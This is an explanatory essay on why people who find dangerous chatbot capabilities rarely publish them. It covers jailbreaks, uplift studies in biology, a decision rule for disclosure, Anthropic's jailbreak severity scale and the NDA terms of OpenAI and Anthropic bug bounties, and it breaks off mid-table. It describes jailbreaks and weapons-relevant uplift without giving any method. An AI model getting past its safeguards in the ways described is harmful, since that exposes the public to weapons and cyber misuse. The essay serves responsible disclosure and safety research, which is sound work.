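# Why people who find dangerous chatbot capabilities rarely publish them

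## What counts as a hazardous finding, and what can its finder do with it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer chatbots to the public, who test them constantly. Some people try to make a chatbot break its rules, others only want to see what it can do, and many post the results on social media, in blogs or in research papers. These posts form a public record of how chatbots fail. A common suspicion is that the more dangerous a finding is, the less likely its finder is to post it in full, which would leave the record least complete on the most dangerous findings. A shortage of such posts wouldn't confirm this, because dangerous findings might simply be rare.

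A finder is anyone who gets a deployed chatbot to show a capability or a flaw, whatever their intentions, so the term includes bored students, professors and terrorists.

### Public probing as an informal audit

In public probing, users and outsiders test deployed chatbots and post their results openly. The practice spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), based on interviews with 28 people who were doing it that winter, reports that exposés of failures appeared within hours of each large company's release of a new model. Earlier attacks on machine-learning systems had required technical skill, but a chatbot accepts plain language, so the interviewees included a distinguished engineer, an artist, several students and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. They were motivated mostly by curiosity and fun,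 and partly by concern about harm. Developers came to rely on the collections of failures that a few prolific posters kept.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit, in the strict sense, as a formal review of whether a system complies with standards, policies or procedures. Public probing has no checklist and no appointed auditor. Its strength is the number and variety of people who take part. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies this strength in older systems. Its main case is Twitter's picture-cropping tool. The company had tested the tool for bias before launch, yet users noticed that it tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. One person posted an odd crop, others tried their own pictures, and some posted evidence against the pattern. The paper divides such an audit into four stages: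 someone starts it, word spreads, users form and test hypotheses, and ideally the company fixes the fault. Professional auditors miss these faults because they lack the users' backgrounds or did not foresee how people would use the system. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system and learned only after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

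The two middle stages depend on openness. Anyone with two photographs could repeat the Twitter test and judge the result by eye. But strangers cannot check a chatbot's instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen without getting hold of the dangerous text themselves, and few readers could tell sound instructions from nonsense. The informal audit therefore works worst on the most serious findings, even when the finder would be glad to publish. The evidence on motives is also incomplete. Inie and colleagues recruited the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, so their interviews reveal little about anyone who keeps quiet.

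### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a model from giving help its developer forbids. For example, a bookshop whose chatbot must never give away the ending of a novel might add a filter that reads each draft reply and blocks spoilers. Developers of real chatbots combine several safeguards to keep them from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse, filter its answers, check who holds an account and monitor use afterwards.

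A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a customer might find a wording that gets a bookshop's chatbot to give away the ending of one detective story. If the same wording works for every book in the shop, it is a *universal jailbreak*, which Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) defines as a technique that consistently gets past safety measures across multiple harmful queries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of government testing, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. Of two leading systems released six months apart, one took an expert ten minutes to break using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than seven hours and a new technique. Finding a jailbreak therefore means little by itself, and its importance depends on how hard it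 was to find and what the model could then do.

*Uplift* is how much further a model takes a person towards a goal than the tools and information they already had. The same model output can therefore provide a lot of uplift at one time and none later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies this reasoning in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have rated as serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. A model that finds it today gives an attacker no uplift, because every scanner detects it.

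Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who have some baseline, usually the internet. In one such comparison at the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the baseline group's odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol in virology (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so a rise in the success rate from 20% to about 54% would be enough to give that ratio. Someone with a feasible protocol would still have to carry out the laboratory work.

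### Three kinds of hazardous finding

A finding is *hazardous* if publishing it in full could help someone cause serious harm. Philosophers call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Three kinds matter for chatbots, and they differ in what makes them dangerous.

*Weapons-relevant uplift* is real help from a chatbot towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The output itself is dangerous, because copied text stays useful even after the developer repairs the chatbot. But a screenshot of a chatbot answering a forbidden question does not establish uplift, because the answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. The UK AI Security Institute attaches this caution to its own results.

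A *working exploit* is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or weakness, in software. Its finder has to decide separately what to disclose about the software and what to disclose about the chatbot. Details about the software help attackers until its maker writes a fix and users install it. The chatbot's developer may want to know that its model can find such flaws or write such code, and whether a jailbreak was necessary. The two decisions can differ because a software company can repair a flaw and announce the fix without ever learning that a chatbot found it, while the jailbreak behind the discovery still works. Some exploits don't involve a jailbreak, because developers permit some of this work. Anthropic tries to stop its Fable 5 model from producing exploits and from finding flaws that other widely available models can't, but wants to allow ordinary searches because defenders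 need them. It also notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch itself, so leaving out the code does not make a post about unpatched software safe.

A *jailbreak that opens many forbidden tasks* need not contain a single dangerous fact. Its danger depends on what the model can do once the jailbreak works. Until the developer fixes the flaw, anyone who reads the jailbreak can use it for their own purposes. It may also work on other companies' models. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its severity. On Anthropic's draft scale, one of four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter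 keeps confidential gets zero.

A finder who uses a broad jailbreak to obtain an exploit has two hazardous findings, the jailbreak and the exploit, and may decide differently about each.

### Who the finders are

Hobbyists probe for amusement, reputation or principle, and public posts suit those aims. Academics also need to publish, but they need to keep their chatbot accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who did not know whether to release their findings, methods or prompts, and who sometimes told only a few close contacts. This account is based on informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the doubt existed but not how common it was. The paper proposes a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules.

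*Security firms* and other professional testers often work under contract to the developer, which then has a say in what they publish. Some testers have no such contract, including the researchers at Amazon and several other companies whose reported jailbreak of Fable 5 reached US officials in June 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The jailbreak's severity remains in dispute. *Journalists* need a story that readers can believe, which usually requires evidence that a chatbot misbehaved but seldom the full method. *Government testers* such as the UK AI Security Institute work in partnership with developers and publish selectively. For example, the institute's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours does not identify the two systems or describe the attacks.

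*Criminals and terrorists* gain from a finding only while it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If the Boko Haram report is right, some malicious finders share what they know, but within their own group.

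### The six options

Whoever the finder is, the choices are the same. They differ in who learns what.

| Option | Who learns of the finding | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Post in full | Everyone, including the developer and anyone who wants to misuse it | The claim, the method and the output |
| Post redacted | Everyone learns that it exists; only the finder and chosen contacts know the rest | The claim, without the method, the harmful output or both |
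| Report privately | The developer, and perhaps a government body or a coordinator | Nothing, unless publication follows |
| Sell | The buyer, and anyone the buyer tells | Nothing |
| Use in silence | The finder and any accomplices; the developer, if its monitoring works | Nothing, unless someone detects the misuse and announces it |
| Do nothing | The finder, perhaps a few friends | Nothing |

In four of the six rows, the public sees nothing, at least at first, so an outsider cannot tell a responsible report from a sale or a crime in progress.

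A finder may also make these choices in sequence, reporting first and posting a redacted account later, or posting in anger after a company ignores a report. Whether posting does more good than harm depends on the finding. A private report may go to an ordinary contact address or into a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Those rules can include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal what it covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave maintain that a person outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak. This is slightly overstated. Anthropic's help pages have included a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats since at least March 2026, though submitting it doesn't guarantee an answer. Both men have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and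 Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

There is little evidence on how often finders stay silent, tell only one developer, or sell what they found. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find flaws do not report them, or tell a single developer when several have the same problem, but they don't say how many. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that malicious finders have an incentive to turn to a black market if they lack a well-paid legitimate channel, but they document no actual sale. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, so it evidently considers such a trade plausible, but this does not prove that much trade takes place.

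Software security has an established routine called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, and publication comes after a fix or an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder, who discovers the flaw; the reporter, often the same person, who notifies the vendor; the vendor, who makes or maintains the product; the deployer, who has to install the patch; and the coordinator, who helps when there are many parties or they do not trust one another. The centre has been a coordinator since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The vendor checks the report and prepares a remedy during an embargo, when nobody publishes by agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this customarily lasts a few months. The parties then disclose the flaw together with its remedy, and deployers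 apply it. The finder accepts a delay but can normally expect the public to hear about the flaw afterward.

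## When does posting a finding do more harm than good?

Coordinated disclosure settles who hears of a flaw first. The finder still has to decide whether the public should hear of it, and in how much detail. One way to decide is to compare a public post with a private report of the same finding to the developer. For the public as a whole, posting is the better choice when

B > q × H

where B is the extra benefit of posting over a private report, q is the added chance that someone misuses the finding because of the post, and H is the harm that this misuse would do. B and q count only the difference that the post makes. If the developer would repair the flaw just as quickly after a private report, the repair adds nothing to B. If criminals already use the technique, their use of it adds nothing to q.

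Two cases in invented units show how the rule works.

| Finding | B | q | H | q × H | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wording that makes a bookshop's chatbot give away endings | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Post |
| Working instructions for part of a weapon | 20 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | Withhold |

The weapons post's expected harm is five times its benefit, even though it does four times as much good as the bookshop post and is a hundred times less likely to be misused.

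A finder can trust the bookshop answer more than the weapons answer. The bookshop post stays worthwhile until q reaches 0.5, so a rough guess at q is good enough. The weapons post would become worthwhile only if q fell below 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000, and nobody has data that could distinguish that from one in 1,000. The finder has to guess, and withholding wrongly loses at most 20 units, while posting wrongly could lose 100,000. The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 units as equal to a certain loss of 100. Anyone who gives catastrophes extra weight would withhold at even lower values of q.

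B covers what other people gain from a post. Users learn not to rely on a safeguard, researchers can repeat the test, rival developers can check their own models, and a slow company comes under pressure to act. The finder's own credit and the risk of a lawsuit or a banned account are separate, but they can push a finder towards the wrong choice. If the weapons post brought its author fame worth 30 units, the public would still lose 80 on balance. The bookshop post would bring the public a net gain of 4, but a finder who expects to lose an account worth 10 will probably keep quiet. If a company bans people for breaking its terms, whatever the value of H, the threat of a ban deters harmless posts about as much as harmful ones. Credit may encourage the more harmful posts, since a more dangerous finding usually impresses more people.

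### How long the harm lasts

H adds up for as long as the finding keeps working, and this time varies greatly between kinds of finding.

An exploit loses most of its value once the software's users install a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks. Downloaded software then often updates itself, and a website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once. A jailbreak works until the developer blocks it. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can block a jailbreak for all users at once, but it cannot update copies of a model that people have downloaded. Some jailbreaks are also hard to fix. Anthropic is more concerned when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

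Instructions for a weapon may stay dangerous indefinitely, because copies remain after the chatbot is fixed. The harm shrinks only if someone develops a defence in the physical world, such as a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against.

Delay helps a lot for some findings and very little for others. Suppose posting an exploit has a benefit B of 20 and, at discovery, a probability q of 0.1 of causing harm H of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the finder should wait. Three months later, most users have installed the patch and H has dropped to 50. The expected harm is now 5, so posting is better if B is still above 5. Delaying publication of a weapon recipe, by contrast, would barely change q or H.

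### What a post gives away

Leaving out the dangerous details makes a post safer, but the post can still do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, describes several kinds of hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a *data hazard*. A general idea, such as Bostrom's example of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, can create an *idea hazard* even without data, because a capable person can work out the rest. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Pointing to a potent idea that is already public creates an *attention hazard*, because an adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for an effective one, and a well-informed warning can shorten that search.

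Posting a chatbot's weapon instructions in full spreads data. Reporting only that a named model gives such instructions, without the method or the output, still spreads the idea that this model is worth the effort of breaking. It may also reveal which kind of weapon experts fear most. Redaction therefore lowers q, but not to zero.

Trying to keep a finding secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable. He recalls *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer who threatens someone over an obscure post could advertise the jailbreak in the same way.

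Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of information far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. He also warns that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and he does not conclude that people should publish less. He describes how harm can occur but deliberately leaves open how common or serious it is, so his paper can help a finder notice a risk but not estimate q.

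### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe take up the question Bostrom left open, at least for deliberate misuse, by asking whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

How much a post helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Publication most helps those in what has been called a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The form of the post changes the size of this group. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste helps even people with almost no skill, while a general description helps only those who can rebuild the technique.

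Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it brings more people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists that they can easily distribute. Software flaws largely meet these conditions, which is why the security community came to favour disclosure after a delay. Anthropic also favours delayed disclosure for ordinary software flaws and holds that public reports help defenders more than attackers.

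The balance of harm and good is worse in other fields. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The balance is even worse in nuclear engineering, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build better shelters.

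Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research papers, before ChatGPT existed. They started from OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of the decision borrowed their arguments from software security, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published the model to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the comparison with software is weak, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that can't be patched, such as recognising people by voice. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

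By these criteria, findings about chatbots fall at both ends of the range. A jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers resembles a flaw in a website, since the company can fix it for everyone. This favours publishing after the fix, but only if the fix removes the underlying weakness. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which suggests that many fixes block one attack and leave others possible. Weapon instructions are at the other end of the range, with the centrifuge blueprint.

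Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify posting a finding on the ground that another researcher will soon publish it, even though this would make q very small in the decision rule. They do accept that a post does less damage if attackers would have found the knowledge themselves. When the expected source is other researchers, they recommend asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise ten finders could each post because they expected the other nine to, even if none of them would have posted without that excuse.

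Their framework covers only security. Open research also advances science and lets outsiders hold AI companies to account, and the authors say these benefits can justify publishing even if it makes misuse somewhat more likely. For a finder, these benefits count toward B.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, after a dispute over a reported jailbreak of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The company wants developers and governments to describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

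An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- *Capability gain* is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
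- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill in using chatbots it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

The sum sets the minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for instance, the jailbreak has already produced a critical flaw in widely used software.

Capability gain can fall to zero as other tools catch up, as it did with Log4Shell. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is, so posting one for finding Log4Shell today would not raise its severity. Under the decision rule, the finding no longer adds any harm beyond what attackers could do without it.

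When a jailbreak provides uplift, posting a confidential technique raises its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. This raises the total score even though the model and the technique have not changed, and it moves the jailbreak to a higher level if the total was already close enough to the threshold. Discoverability corresponds roughly to q and is the only score the finder controls.

Scoring confidential techniques at zero is generous because it assumes that nobody else will find them, which Shevlane and Dafoe would want to check first. A reporter's silence protects people less when the technique is easier to find. The draft is also unclear about how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but so far known only to one discreet reporter. It could get the full score for being so easy that it might as well be public, or a zero because the reporter kept it confidential.

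Other scales leave publicity out. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, ranks jailbreaks with a score from 0 to 10, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable makes up 25% of the score, and the share of tested models that are vulnerable makes up 15%. The range of subjects on which the jailbreak works and the danger of its output make up 30% each. Leaving publicity out makes sense for a buyer who wants to compare techniques, but it means the score can't help a finder judge the effect of publishing one. Neither scale has a term for B, so a high score on either doesn't prove that the public should not be told.

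### Why finders seldom know the harm

Applying the decision rule requires a value for H, which a finder with an alarming screenshot rarely has. Two 2026 studies of biology novices, both using models from around mid-2025, show how hard it is to get from a chatbot's answers to real-world harm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters (classifiers) switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus.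 The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot could therefore have hindered novices slightly, had no effect, or more than doubled their chance of success.

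The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. Success was rarer than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The chatbot group also got further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from these models in these conditions, but it does not show that there was no effect.

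The other study took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight test sets relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with chatbots or without them. Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices with chatbots scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

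Even as a ratio of probabilities, this gain is above the top of the interval that Hong and colleagues found. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though the tasks differ so much that the comparison is only rough. The most obvious reason is that the studies measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues marked answers on a screen, while Hong and colleagues tested whether living cells had survived and whether a sample contained enough virus. Much of the skill in laboratory work is manual and visual, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any chatbot.

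Test questions also give novices a head start, because experts write them in the correct technical terms and each has a definite answer. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to ask and then recognise a bad reply. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials for one of the tasks. The chatbot group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were not correct more often. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect on one test set, where every participant received the key research paper in advance and the chatbot group did no better than the others (53.4% against 58.2%). They suspect that chatbots had mostly been helping people find such papers. An omission in the instructions to participants and some refusals by the models make that result less certain.

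The two studies can both be right. A chatbot may help a novice a lot with planning but only a little with lab work, which would fit the UK AI Security Institute's result on written virology protocols. If so, an accurate answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of a large H. A finder could also underestimate H. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case, because models and their users' skills keep improving. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial does not measure how much a chatbot would help with those.

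Even developers, with far greater resources, can be unsure how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A member of the public who has seen only one conversation knows much less.

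### Checking a dangerous answer

A person who gets exploit code from a chatbot can run it on their own computer to see whether it works, but they can't safely test weapon instructions. Making a regulated pathogen to test a recipe would be dangerous, and without official permission it could be a serious crime. Even asking an expert to check the instructions means sharing them with another person.

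Judging the answer by reading it takes specialists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 biology questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Fifteen experts with doctorates needed three rounds of review to write the questions and agree on which ones were dangerous, and that work did not include judging any answers. Novices are poor at such judgements and tend not to notice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used chatbots and said they were 100% confident in an answer scored only about 45% on average.

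Almost no one who finds a dangerous capability can run a proper trial of uplift. Marshall and colleagues describe such trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Hong and colleagues needed a suitable laboratory, approval from an ethics board, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which authorised publication of the results after assessing the risks.

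A finder who is unsure of H can still use the decision rule, but has to estimate how likely each value of H is. In the weapons finding, B is 20 and q is 0.001. Suppose the instructions are either worthless (H = 0) or sound (H = 100,000). Posting is then the better choice only if the finder thinks the chance that they are sound is below 20%. A layperson who has read that chatbots make things up might easily estimate 10%, post the text, and be wrong. The finder cannot take back a post that turns out to be accurate. A private report avoids this gamble, because the developer can ask specialists to check the answer, and the finder can still post it later if it turns out to be nonsense.

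Researchers who study uplift face the same choice about their own results. Zhang and colleagues describe their paper as an attention hazard, since publishing it tells people that chatbots can raise novices to expert level on some tasks. They published it because they thought hiding the evidence would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared, but they reported only overall results and left out details that someone could use. This is a sensible compromise under the decision rule, because most of B comes from the overall results and most of q × H comes from the details.

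### Many finders and one post

So far the rule has assumed a single finder. When several people make the same discovery, the most willing of them decides for everyone. If ten finders each have a probability of 0.1 of posting, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody posts is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one of them posts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If N people find the same capability and each independently posts it with probability p, the chance that at least one of them posts it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that chance passes 90% with 22 finders.

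Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that letting each finder decide alone can lead to bad decisions even if every finder is well-meaning. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative by the typical size of an error (one standard deviation), a single person wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about one half. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the low ones don't prevent the action, because the person with the highest estimate can act alone. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then the staff of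 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

The 65% figure assumes that finders decide independently, but real finders do not. They read the same arguments, copy the same well-known researchers and often work under similar contracts. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a post would stay at 10%. For a case in between, suppose the community is equally likely to be cautious, in which case nobody posts, or relaxed, in which case each finder independently posts with probability 0.2. Each person's overall probability is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one post falls from 65% to about 45%.

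Differences between finders, by contrast, raise the chance that someone posts. In a group of nine careful people who would each post with probability 0.01 and one enthusiast who would post with probability 0.91, the average is again 0.1, but the chance of a post is about 92% if they decide independently. The formula therefore can't be used as a forecast, because nobody knows how many people have made a given discovery, and the most reckless of them matters far more than the average.

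"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. One way to follow it is to assume that your own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and correct for that. In the paper's model, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but with four people, each should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation above zero. Another way is to share information and vote, but this works badly for hazardous findings because the finders may not know of each other and would have to spread the finding to discuss it. They could instead imagine how a vote among them would go, or defer to an existing institution such as a coordinator.

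The curse also works in reverse. If publication needs the consent of ten people, such as co-authors, an employer's lawyers and the developer, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that somebody blocks a useful post is again 65%. Finders who work under contract may face this problem more often than the original one.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, uses one of their concessions against them. They admit that a principle of conformity might have done badly in the past, when dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too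 deferential for other reasons, in which case some rashness would have helped.

Fear of bans and lawsuits already holds back people who find chatbot flaws. Where that fear keeps them from posting harmless flaws, more deference to others' judgment would make things worse. The case for deference is much stronger for weapons findings, where one mistaken post can do lasting harm. Even then, a finder who imagines how colleagues would vote on posting should not count every silent colleague as a vote against it, since some may have signed a contract that forbids posting.

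## What do bounty contracts and the law let a finder publish?

Contracts are one reason people who find chatbot flaws rarely publish them. A company that pays for a dangerous jailbreak usually makes the finder sign an NDA first, and its published terms show roughly what the finder gives up. Laws on computer misuse, copyright, exports and weapons apply whether or not the finder has signed anything, though some of them let an honest finder publish more than the contracts do.

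### OpenAI's biology bounty

The series began in July 2025 with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for its user. Testers had to find a single prompt that would make the model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which took applications from late August, added that the attempt must not trigger the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five, all biological, and limited testing to Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

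On 9 July 2026, before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme with a $50,000 reward.

| Round | Task | Top reward | Who may take part | What the NDA covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Invited testers and applicants OpenAI accepts | All prompts, completions, findings and communications |
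| GPT-5, August 2025 | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | The same | The same |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | The same | The same |
| Permanent programme, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Not stated in the announcement |

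The NDA in the first three rounds covered the tester's prompts, the model's answers ("completions"), the tester's conclusions and all communication with OpenAI. The published terms set no end date and make no exception for failed attempts, so a tester who spent weeks on the challenge without success couldn't publish that either. After 27 July only GPT-5.6 remained in the programme. OpenAI tells participants about later changes, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement which newer models the programme covers.

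In the first three rounds, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. Anyone who later succeeded with a different jailbreak could get only a smaller award, at the company's discretion. The July announcement does not mention being first. Even the higher sum is less than a third of the maximum OpenAI pays for the worst conventional security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported in November that the company had raised that maximum to nearly $172,000.

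OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text on a web page that makes a user's AI agent leak private data. When the program launched in March, OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to its private campaigns. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic has raised its rewards too. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as CBRN and cybersecurity. The following year, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a round on CBRN with rewards of up to $25,000. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), set the maximum at $35,000. The questions that participants must get the model to answer are now all biological, though people still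 call this a CBRN bounty. Anthropic chooses the participants, grades the answers for detail and accuracy, and alone decides how much to pay for each jailbreak.

A participant may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not reveal any jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the questions, the safeguards, the models under test or the names of other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit, with no time limit.

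Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anthropic announced it on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, but didn't describe the terms there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic pays nothing for submissions.

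Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. Anthropic built the open programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5, and nothing similar has happened over biology. A more charitable explanation is that weapon instructions, unlike a blocked jailbreak, stay dangerous. This would justify keeping the answers secret, but it doesn't explain why participants aren't allowed to mention even that a repaired flaw existed.

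### One finder under three contracts

Suppose a finder's jailbreak works on both the sponsor's model and a rival's, and the sponsor blocks it after three weeks. Bounty programmes differ in what they then let the finder say.

| Who wants to know | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
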